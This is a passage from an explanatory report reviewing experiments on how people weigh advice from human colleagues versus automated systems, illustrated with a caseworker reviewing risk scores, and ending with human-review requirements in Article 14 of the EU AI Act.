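Participants in the French experiment had to follow one source or the other. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), participants could ignore both advisors, and often did. They screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among those who did rely on advice, participants who liked the automation better than the person increasingly favoured it in the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to which advisor people relied on. Marchand and colleagues report that participants learned the advisors' reliability, 50 or 70 per cent, from experience and not from a label, and that they favoured the automation at first but shifted towards the human.

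One reason the caseworker might ignore both advisors is that a yes-or-no question has only two answers. If she thinks no visit is needed and the advisors disagree with each other, one of them must agree with her. She is then always in a two-to-one majority and may feel no need to reconsider. With numerical scores, both advisors can disagree with her and with each other.

A mine-detection experiment from 2023 did the most to make the human advisor seem real. Its 50 psychology students each met another "participant", in fact a member of the research team, and drew from a hat to decide who would command and who would advise. The researchers rigged the draw so that the student always commanded. The "co-commander" then went to the next room, supposedly to enter advice in advance. The students decided whether each of 340 sonar images of the seabed showed a mine, saw advice from the co-commander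 and an automated system, and decided again. The system was right about 70 per cent of the time and the co-commander 73 per cent, but the students didn't know this.

The researchers reported how much the students trusted each advisor, but left whose advice they followed for a separate publication. Trust in the automated system fell over the session, while trust in the co-commander showed no clear change. The researchers analysed the two separately and did not test whether trust in the system fell more than trust in the co-commander. Students also trusted the co-commander more when the system missed mines than when it raised false alarms, although this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). If the difference is real, the kind of mistakes a program makes can affect how much a reviewer trusts a human colleague.

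Marchand and colleagues cite three other dual-advisor experiments in which people trusted the human more than the program when both seemed to be experts. One suggested explanation is that people infer more expertise from a human's credentials than from a program's.

### When the advisors agree

The caseworker may also find that her colleague and the software both recommend a visit. Smith and van Wagoner studied this in *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams*, using experiments on face recognition and hiring. In one, 299 people played security officers deciding whether a visitor's face matched a staff photograph. They saw one verdict from a colleague and one from an AI program, and the two agreed on half the photographs. Across these experiments, people were more likely to make the same decision as the AI when the human agreed with it.

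This result could occur even if a colleague's endorsement doesn't make an AI more persuasive. Suppose a participant ignores Iris and makes the same decision as Sam 70 per cent of the time. She will match Iris 70 per cent of the time when Sam and Iris agree, and 30 per cent of the time when they disagree. Her agreement with the AI is 40 percentage points higher when Sam agrees with it, although she never considered its recommendation.

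Several AI advisors can also agree with one another. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction with a short explanation written by a language model, and answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70 per cent of the test cases, while participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

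With three AIs, people responded far more strongly to a unanimous panel than to a majority of two to one.

| Task | Changed their answer to match a unanimous panel | Changed it to match a majority of two | Kept a correct answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept it when a majority of two was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
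| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Giving unanimous advice extra weight is reasonable up to a point. If three advisors are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7 per cent (0.3³). Unanimous advice is therefore right 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or 93 per cent, of the time. One dissent should make a large difference, because a majority of two is right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single advisor.

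But the AIs in this experiment were simple decision models built from the same 500 training cases, so they would tend to make some of the same mistakes. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would have been. The same would apply to an office that bought three risk scores calculated from the same records. The researchers also didn't randomize when the panel agreed. Unanimous panels may have been more common on easier cases, so part of the difference in the table may be due to how easy the cases were.

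Whether the AI advisors agreed mattered more than how many there were. Three AIs led to more accurate answers than one on income and dating, but five brought no further gain, and accuracy didn't improve at all when the five split three to two. Participants also didn't change their answers significantly more often with a larger panel.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not compare the AIs with a panel of human advisors. They cite earlier work in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple visual questions, but were more influenced by robots when the answer was uncertain. In a further study with 88 people, the researchers made the AIs seem more human. On some tasks, participants found these AIs more useful, but on average they did not conform to them more.

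### A colleague the reviewer knows

None of these experiments compared a computer with a person the participant had worked with before. Nass and colleagues had participants share an evaluation, but only with a computer. The students looking for mines met their advisor, but they competed individually for a bonus and couldn't discuss the images with the advisor. Sam Smith was only a name on a screen. No participant could ask the human advisor a question or had to face the advisor after rejecting the advice. The claim that people weight a computer's advice like a teammate's therefore assumes that results from experiments with strangers would also hold for advisors people know.

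A history of working together could be enough to make that assumption false. Suppose the caseworker's own estimates are typically off by 20 points. Her colleague's are off by 10 on cases involving infants, which he knows well, and by 30 on those involving teenagers. If their errors are independent, the formula gives a best weight on his advice of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.80, for infants and 400 / (400 + 900), or 0.31, for teenagers. If the two kinds of case are equally common and she knows only his overall record, the best single weight is 400 / (400 + 500), or 0.44. Someone who knows him can therefore use his advice much more selectively than a stranger could. She could learn the same about software, but only if she finds out where its scores were wrong.

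It is just as hard to infer from studies of strangers how being able to ask a teammate for advice affects people's decisions. In two of their experiments, Smith and van Wagoner let some participants choose whether to see the AI's verdict. These participants agreed with the AI less often overall than those who saw it automatically, because some chose not to look. Those who did look agreed with it more. But people who ask for help may already be unsure of their own answer, so this doesn't show that asking makes advice more convincing. These participants were also asking for an answer, whereas a caseworker who goes to her colleague's desk usually wants his reasons.

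A direct test would recruit caseworkers who have shared an office for some time and show each of them scores under three labels: a colleague from that office, an unknown caseworker from another office, and the software. The difference in the weight they give scores under the two human labels would measure the effect of familiarity, and the difference between the unknown caseworker and the software would measure the effect of the advice coming from a person rather than software. The researchers would have to use scores the colleague really gave, because a caseworker who knows him well might notice a score he would never give.

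## What happens to the weights after the advisor makes a mistake?

A caseworker who sees risk scores every day will eventually find one that is badly wrong, and she will also see her colleague make a bad mistake. If she then loses more trust in the scores than in her colleague, or the reverse, she will no longer give them equal weight, even if she did at first.

One hypothesis, the perfect automation schema, predicts that people will judge software more harshly than a person for the same mistake. They expect a machine to be consistent and nearly flawless but expect a person to slip now and then, so the machine's mistake disappoints them more. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, links this to a theory from communication research that people change their opinion of someone more when that person breaks their expectations than when the person meets them. If this is right, people should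 give a computer's advice more weight than a person's before they see an error, and after one they should reduce that weight more than they would for a person.

### When one error justifies a large drop

High expectations alone don't justify no longer trusting software after one mistake. Suppose the caseworker has checked 100 of its scores and found 99 right. Another error brings its record to 99 out of 101, or 98 per cent, which is still better than that of a colleague who is right 85 per cent of the time.

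She would react very differently if she believed that a program either works or is broken. Suppose she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the software works and gets 1 file in 100 wrong, and a 5 per cent chance that it is faulty and gets half of them wrong. She then expects it to be right 97 per cent of the time. After one error, the chance that it is faulty becomes

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.725

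and its expected accuracy falls to 0.275 × 0.99 + 0.725 × 0.50, or 63 per cent. One more mistake by her colleague, whose record she has known for years, changes almost nothing. It was reasonable for her to prefer the software before the error, and it is reasonable to prefer him afterwards. A steeper drop for the computer therefore isn't irrational in itself. It depends on whether people have reason to think that the error came from a lasting fault.

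### Evidence that people are harder on the computer

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes some of the early experiments, in which participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. After each decision, they saw the answer from a program called a contrast detector. At the end, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the program had made. Participants could then earn cafeteria coupons based on ten randomly chosen slides, and they chose whether to rely on their own decisions or the program's. Among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81 per cent still chose their own.

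These participants had no human advisor, so they may simply have overrated their own judgment. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, some of whom received help from a human instead of a program. The students again tended to rely on themselves. Later researchers cite this work for both parts of the schema, that people expect more of an automated aid than of a human one and that they trust it less after a failure.

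Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". They studied which forecaster people choose, not how much weight they give its advice.

Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) measured how much people used the advice. Participants made 14 forecasts for scheduling hospital operating rooms, a task they didn't know. The advice came from either "an advanced computer system" or a person experienced in managing operating rooms, whom they had never met. At one point, the advisor gave bad advice. Overall, participants didn't use the human's advice more than the computer's, but after the bad advice, their use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than their use of the human's.

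This result supports the schema's second prediction but not its first, because participants had shown no general preference for the computer. Something other than high expectations of the computer may therefore explain why they were more forgiving of the human advisor. Participants said they had much more in common with the human than with the computer, although they had no relationship with either, and people may find it easier to excuse a mistake they can imagine making themselves.

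A press release about the experiment, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), makes a stronger claim than the published paper. It says participants rapidly abandoned the computer, and quotes Prahl as saying that automation has to err only once for people to stop using it. The paper supports a larger decrease in the use of the computer's advice, but not total abandonment.

In later experiments for his dissertation, Prahl also had a new advisor take over from the old one. He found that people judged automated advisors more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and that the difference was greater when the automated advisor had replaced a human. If this holds in offices, people may judge software's first mistakes more harshly when it has taken over a colleague's job than when it was there from the start.

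The results of Bogert and colleagues on bad advice and of the mine-detection experiment point the same way, though weakly.

An experiment from 2020 comes closest to testing whether equal weights last. Participants did an objective, impersonal task with a human or algorithmic advisor who was either familiar or unfamiliar to them. The researchers found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar humans and algorithms, but they did find one between familiar advisors that made errors. Demonstrating that the advisor could learn offset the effect of familiarity. This fits the calculation above, since an error is weaker evidence of a lasting fault if the program can correct itself.

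### Evidence that they aren't

Between November 2020 and April 2021, researchers ran three online experiments that contradict the schema. Participants made ten decisions with help from an AI system based on neural networks, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced colleague. The researchers told everyone that their advisor was more than 90 per cent reliable. For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In the first experiment, the advisor recommended a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts. In the second, it estimated that 8 per cent of a simulated X-ray was suspicious, when the correct figure was 59 per cent. The third used the same kind of image task, presented as a safety check at a chemical plant.

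After the last decision, participants rated their trust in the advisor from 0 to 100. The averages here include those who saw an error and those who didn't.

| Task | Participants | Experienced colleague | AI system | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 268 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 274 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the colleague more on every task. An error lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant experiments, but the researchers found no sign that trust in the machines fell more than trust in the colleague. In the loan experiment, an error lowered trust by only about 4 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

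People didn't seem to think the machines were flawless either. On average across all three sources, they estimated the advisor's reliability at 85 per cent for loans, 77 per cent for X-rays and 75 per cent for the chemical plant, although it had been right at least nine times out of ten. The researchers suggest that people may have an "imperfect automation schema".

But one of their exclusions could have hidden a difference. They removed participants who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. That was 19 people in the loan experiment, 32 in the X-ray experiment and 26 in the chemical plant experiment, or 13 to 21 per cent of those who had seen an error. If more people followed the AI's mistake than the colleague's, the remaining AI group would have been more sceptical, making the effect of the error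 harder to compare.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues returned to simulated X-rays and compared an AI system with a human expert and a human novice. Each participant's advisor was perfect at first, then made errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Their trust in the advisor and reliance on its advice grew, fell with the errors and recovered afterwards, and they forgave all three advisors about equally.

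*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), a doctoral dissertation, found the reverse of what the schema predicts. In its last experiment, 329 participants searched for terrorists, injured civilians and bombs in video clips from inside a building. They watched two feeds at once, each with a recommendation from a "teammate". Some believed that their teammates were robots. Others believed they were two students who had done the study earlier, so the human "teammates" were strangers. These participants saw photographs of the students, which Ross had made by blending many faces.

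After each error, the teammate's next recommendation was always correct, and Ross measured how often participants agreed with it. When the error had been easy or moderately easy to spot, participants agreed with human teammates less often than with robots. When it had been hard to spot, they agreed with both about equally often. The kind of teammate explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement (η² = 0.05), while about 52 per cent was explained by how easy the error was to spot. Over the whole session, participants agreed with human teammates 79 per cent of the time and with robots 81 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

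Much of this agreement might have nothing to do with trust. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, people who watched a single feed without help were correct about 82 per cent of the time.

### Why the results conflict

Even obvious errors did not produce the schema's pattern of people being harder on the computer. When a suspicious area of 59 per cent was reported as 8 per cent, an error that is hard to overlook, people forgave the machines as readily as the colleague. In Ross's experiment, obvious errors counted more against the human advisors than against the machines.

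The effect of a mistake may depend on how people recognise it. In the visual tasks, participants could see that the advisor was wrong. A person who overlooks a terrorist in plain sight looks careless, but a robot may have missed him because of a poor camera. When a forecast about an operating room turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the advisor made a mistake that will recur or was unlucky. People may be more willing to attribute a human's bad forecast to luck, but none of these researchers directly compared errors in visual tasks with errors in forecasts.

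In the loan and X-ray experiments, unlike earlier ones, the human colleague was an expert, which helps explain why participants trusted the colleague more overall. Rieger and colleagues found that people trusted an expert most, then the AI, then a novice, so whether the AI is trusted more than the human depends on which human it is compared with. But expertise doesn't explain how people react to errors. Prahl and Van Swol's human was also experienced, and people treated the human's errors more leniently than the computer's, whereas Rieger and colleagues found no difference in forgiveness between the AI and either human.

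People's ratings of trust can also differ from their behaviour. In the loan experiment, people trusted the colleague more, but the source didn't affect how far their decisions departed from the recommendations. In Ross's experiment, trust in a teammate had a correlation of only 0.37 with agreement, so differences in trust accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences in agreement (0.37²). This could explain why studies that rely on ratings find a preference for humans when studies that measure behaviour don't. It can't explain why Ross's results conflict with those of Prahl and Van Swol, because both experiments measured behaviour.

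Those experiments differed greatly in how many errors people saw. The schema concerns what happens when a machine that people thought nearly perfect turns out not to be. Ross had to limit the analysis of obvious errors to teammates that were right 75 per cent of the time, because a programming fault had spoiled part of the data for the more reliable ones. Each of these teammates made 15 errors in 60 clips. Participants can hardly have expected perfection after the first few, so later errors did not test the schema. The result is therefore weak evidence against it, though it is informative about how people work with a mediocre advisor.

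The loan and X-ray experiments had the opposite limitation, because only three decisions followed the error. The researchers also measured departures from the recommendations over all ten decisions, including the seventh, where the recommendation was wrong and a careful participant had to depart from it. A short-lived difference in how people treated the colleague and the machines would be hard to detect in that total.

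The experiments give more support to the idea that errors lower trust in any advisor than to the idea that they especially damage trust in computers. The best evidence for the second idea comes from forecasting tasks, and the caseworker's risk scores are also forecasts. But Darrah and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even after feedback showed participants that the algorithm was imperfect.

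None of these experiments on errors used a language model as the advisor. People who use chatbots have probably seen them make mistakes and may not expect perfection. If so, the schema would predict a smaller drop after an error. A fluent explanation could also make a wrong answer harder to spot, and the difference Ross found between obvious and hidden errors suggests that such a mistake would barely reduce people's reliance on the advice.

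### Weights at first contact and later

Most experiments that report similar weights measure how people use advice from an advisor they have just met. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, gave no feedback on the advisor's answers, so we can't infer from their results what the weights would have been a month later.

Suppose the caseworker first gives the software and her colleague a weight of 0.4 each. Both make a bad mistake on the fourth file, and she finds out before opening the fifth. From then on she gives the software 0.25 and her colleague 0.35. A researcher who studied only the first four files would report equal weights. Over ten files, the averages would be 0.31 for the software and 0.37 for the colleague, and the gap between these averages would keep growing with more files, even though she changed her weights only once.

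If she never learns how her cases turn out, she has no reason to revise her initial weights, which may stay equal for years even if the software deserves more or less trust than her colleague. She is also more likely to learn about false alarms than missed cases, because a visit prompted by a high score can reveal that the family is fine, while she may never hear that a low score was wrong if it led her not to visit. In Ross's experiment, participants agreed with the next recommendation 80 per cent of the time after a false alarm and 95 per cent after a missed signal. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms could therefore lose trust in software that is more accurate than she realizes.

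An office could instead collect the outcomes and tell reviewers how accurate each source has been. In one experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that guidance showing the accuracy of algorithmic and human forecasts could eliminate the effects of feedback on which kind people preferred. They measured choices rather than weights, so researchers still need to test whether such guidance would also keep one memorable mistake from changing the weight a reviewer gives the next score.

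## How many computer errors does a reviewer catch at these weights?

Suppose the caseworker gives every advisor a weight of 0.4, close to the usual average in the experiments. Equal weights are right only if the advisors are equally accurate.

Assume that her own estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points around the true value, that neither she nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The expected squared error of her final answer is then

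(1 − weight)² × own error variance + weight² × advisor's error variance.

This error is smallest at the weight given by the earlier formula, which is her own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

Without advice, the caseworker's mean squared error would be 400. At a weight of 0.4 on the advice, her own errors contribute 0.36 × 400, or 144, and the advisor's contribute 0.16 times the advisor's variance.

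| Advisor's standard deviation | Mean squared error at a weight of 0.4 | Best weight | Mean squared error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 208 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.2 | 320 |

If her advisor is as accurate as she is, a weight of 0.4 leaves her squared error only slightly above the minimum. With the better advisor, her squared error is twice the minimum, and with the worse one it is no lower than it would be without advice. If the software is the better advisor and her colleague the worse one, giving both the same weight shows neither aversion nor appreciation, but she relies too little on the software and too much on him.

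Raising or lowering her trust in all three advisors together would barely help her. If she hears from them equally often, her mean squared error is 256 at a weight of 0.4 and about 255 at 0.36, the best single weight for all three. If she matches the weight to each advisor, the error falls to 200.

She would gain from doing this even if she misjudged her own ability. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who misperceives the ratio of the advisor's error variance to her own. If the caseworker thinks this ratio is three times its true value, she overrates her accuracy relative to the advisors' and gives the three of them weights of 0.25, 0.57 and 0.08. Her mean squared error is then about 235, still lower than with any single weight for all three. But with the advisor who is as accurate as she is, she would do better to ignore her impression and average the two estimates.

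### What happens to a single bad score

A weight of 0.4 passes on 40 per cent of any error in the advice. Suppose a family's correct score is 50 and the caseworker also estimates 50, but the software gives 90 because someone merged two families' records. She settles on 66. She has reduced the error from 40 points to 16 but hasn't caught it, and if the office visits every family above 60, this family gets a needless visit.

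To catch the error, she would have to notice that this score deserves no weight. We can't tell from her average weight whether she would. If a fifth of the scores are badly wrong, a reviewer who gives those no weight and the rest 0.5 has an average of 0.4, the same as a reviewer who gives every score 0.4.

### When the software uses facts she already has

If a risk score is calculated from the same file a reviewer reads, its errors may not be independent of hers. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* by dividing what the human and the AI know into many small cues. They define the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. People who treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence count the shared cues twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

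Suppose the caseworker draws on 40 equally informative facts and the software on 10, so their errors have standard deviations of 20 and 40. If they share no facts, giving the software's advice a weight of 0.2 cuts her mean squared error from 400 to 320. If she already knows all ten of the software's facts, the advice adds no information, so the best weight is 0 and a weight of 0.2 raises her error to 448. A weight of 0.2 increases her error if she knows at least seven of the ten facts, and a weight of 0.4 does so if she knows even one.

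Amin and colleagues use their model to compare decisions made by the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI advice. With little overlap, even people who neglect the overlap gain from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one makes them better. With high overlap, either the human or the AI always does better alone than the human does with advice. If the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually decides best at all three levels of overlap. These theoretical results depend on how people combine evidence in the model, but they show why a program's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value as an advisor.

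### Approving or rejecting a recommendation

When the caseworker can only approve or reject a recommendation, she either corrects a mistake or lets it through unchanged. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes such decisions with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal (here, correct advice) from noise.

In their model, the human first reaches a decision alone and keeps it if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, she accepts its advice at one rate when it is correct (the hit rate) and at another when it is wrong (the false alarm rate). The model also assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's. The final decision is right in three situations:

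- Both were right from the start.
- The human was right, the AI was wrong, and she rejected its advice.
- The human was wrong, the AI was right, and she accepted its advice.

Suppose the caseworker alone is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. When they disagree, she accepts 60 per cent of its good advice and 40 per cent of its bad advice. The share of correct final decisions is

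0.70 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.788.

In 100 files, the AI makes 20 errors. The caseworker corrects 8.4 of them, or 42 per cent, but wrongly overrules the AI in 9.6 of the 80 files it got right. Together they make 21.2 errors, slightly more than the AI alone.

The share of computer errors that a reviewer corrects is therefore a misleading target on its own. The table compares this caseworker with others who are just as accurate before seeing the advice.

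| Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 53% | 53% | 33% | 75.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 6% | 66% | 88.4% |

The caseworker who ignores all advice corrects the most AI errors but also makes the fewest correct decisions. The caseworkers in the last three rows accept advice equally often, in about 20 of the 38 files where they initially disagree with the AI. Their accuracy ranges from 75 to 88 per cent because they differ in which advice they accept. A researcher who measured only how often they switched would miss this difference.

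The model measures this ability separately from the general willingness to accept advice. Writing z for the conversion of a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, the two measures are

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

A discrimination of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad. A positive bias means she tends to reject advice, and a negative bias means she tends to accept it. If the caseworker accepts 60 per cent of good advice and 40 per cent of bad advice, her discrimination is about 0.5 and her bias is 0.

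Bias matters most when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues examined, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. The participants could have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without learning to recognise its mistakes. But a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can do no better than accept everything and match the AI, which makes the review pointless.

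### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if not, a second human decides the case independently.

With the same accuracies as before, and a second caseworker who is also right 70 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions is

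0.70 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.826.

This is better than both the AI alone and the caseworker with advice. The second caseworker's judgment has the same effect as accepting 70 per cent of good advice and 30 per cent of bad advice. The first caseworker would therefore do as well if she could judge the AI's advice as accurately as a colleague can judge the case from scratch. The second caseworker has to give an opinion on 38 of every 100 files.

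Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting manipulated videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers used recorded answers rather than a live trial, pairing people who had judged the same case without AI advice. The second human was therefore another participant, not a colleague who knew the first.

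The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The individual intervals for four of the ten sets included zero. The procedure required a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

People who received some kind of explanation of the AI's advice usually still did worse than the procedure. The procedure did better in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three in which it did worse involved the fake hotel reviews, where a second person's judgment is barely better than chance and so helps little.

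The choice of the second person matters in other tasks too. When Berger and colleagues drew the tie-breaker from the least accurate third of participants, the procedure did worse than AI advice. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, it did 5.6 to 17 points better than AI advice, depending on the first person's accuracy. An office with one outstanding caseworker should therefore reserve her for settling disagreements.

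### The procedure catches fewer computer errors

The hybrid confirmation tree's gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, the tree was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was correct 11.9 points less often. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

When the AI disagreed with them, people with AI advice mostly kept their own answers. They accepted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. In four of the ten sets, the researchers inferred these rates by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't. The second human sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong.

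Whether an office should prefer this procedure depends on what its reviewers are there to do. The total number of errors is usually what matters, because a child left in danger is in the same danger whether a caseworker or a program made the mistake. But some errors are worse than others. If the AI's mistakes are rarer but more harmful than the ones people make when they overrule it, the procedure could be the worse choice despite its higher accuracy. An average over ten tasks can't show whether that is the case in child protection.

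The procedure gives an office some control over which errors it makes. Most such programs produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that probability counts as a recommendation to visit. With a threshold of zero, the AI always recommends a visit, so two caseworkers must both decide against one before the office leaves the family alone. With the highest threshold, both caseworkers must favour a visit. Thresholds in between trade missed cases against needless visits.

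### Do people and computers make different mistakes?

The calculation for the second caseworker assumed that she is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the AI is right. But in the data, when the first human and the AI disagreed, the second human was right in 71 per cent of cases if the AI was right and in only 47 per cent if it was wrong. People evidently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI does.

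If the second caseworker in the example is right in 71 per cent of one kind of disagreement and 47 per cent of the other, the share of correct decisions falls from 82.6 to 79.6 per cent. That is still better than the 75.4 per cent the first caseworker would reach by accepting advice at the rates found in the data. But it is slightly below the AI alone, so involving people no longer makes the office's decisions more accurate.

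*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with real decisions. It compared the procedure with a majority vote of three people in six datasets, including forecasts by language models. In effect, the procedure replaces one of the three human voters with a machine. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the human majority and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets.

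The researchers also measured how much more often pairs of decision-makers agreed than their accuracy would produce by chance. By this measure, two people agreed more than a person and the machine did in five of the six sets. In the sixth, on rearrests, the person and the machine agreed slightly more. This supports the earlier point that software can deserve more weight than an equally accurate colleague, because its mistakes overlap less with the caseworker's. It also means that a second person brought in to check the computer can repeat the first person's mistake.

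### When reviewers know the program is better

Reviewers can lose accuracy even when they know exactly how often the program is right. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 people decided whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and they learned the correct answer after every trial.

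Participants working alone were right about 84 per cent of the time, assuming the two colours were equally common. With the computer aid, they were right about 90 per cent of the time, but they would have reached 93 per cent by copying it without looking at the images. None of them had a human advisor, so we can't tell whether they would have used an equally accurate human expert just as poorly.

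In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. By a rough calculation, someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. But participants did no better than those in the other experiment, who didn't see the number. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored it to save effort. Printing a confidence level beside a risk score may therefore do little to help a caseworker recognise wrong scores.

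In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) asked participants to look for aircraft on course to conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, participants using the aid were more accurate when it was right. When it was wrong, they made more errors and took longer to answer correctly. The more reliable aid had a larger effect on their choices.

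The researchers fitted these choices and response times to a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold. With the less reliable aid, participants relied mainly on the evidence from the aircraft. With the more reliable aid, they treated the advice itself as evidence, which pushed them directly towards an answer. This pattern was stronger in people who trusted the aid more.

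Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors when the software is better, although fewer errors may get past them in total. Suppose one program makes 25 errors in 100 files and the caseworker corrects 15 of them (60 per cent), leaving 10. A better program makes 5 errors in 100 files and she corrects 1 (20 per cent), leaving 4. The office ends up with fewer errors using the better program, but the caseworker's review contributes much less to its accuracy.

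### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

If people can't tell good advice from bad, a program could try to do it for them. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. In the main condition, participants gave their own estimate first. They then saw a risk-assessment algorithm's estimate, and could revise theirs, only if a separate program predicted that the algorithm's was more accurate. This happened in 37 per cent of cases.

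The score in the table below is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Advice accepted | Wrongly predicted a violation | Missed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 68% | 39% | 44% |
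| When likely to help | 0.781 | 74% | 23% | 51% |

Participants accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time. This was true even when the researchers chose the cases at random, so the advice apparently gained influence mainly because it was shown less often. But the random group still made worse predictions than the group that always saw the advice, so the gain in accuracy came from choosing the right cases rather than from greater acceptance. In another condition, the researchers used the real outcomes to show the advice only when it was better than the participant's estimate. The score then rose to 0.825, higher than that of the algorithm alone.

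The group with selected advice had the best score of the four in the table, but it also missed the most violations. If a child protection office saw the same pattern, it would make fewer needless visits and overlook more children in danger. The office couldn't judge from an average score whether that was an improvement.

Noti and Chen say their design transfers the task of monitoring from the human to the AI. The program decided when participants' judgment needed correcting, and in most cases they never saw the algorithm's estimate, so they couldn't check it. A caseworker working this way might make better decisions, but she would see too few of the software's scores to notice if it began to go wrong.

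## Do people who review automated decisions behave this way at work?

Laws that require human review rely on a person to notice a wrong recommendation and overrule it. The most prominent example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education.

### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in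 a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

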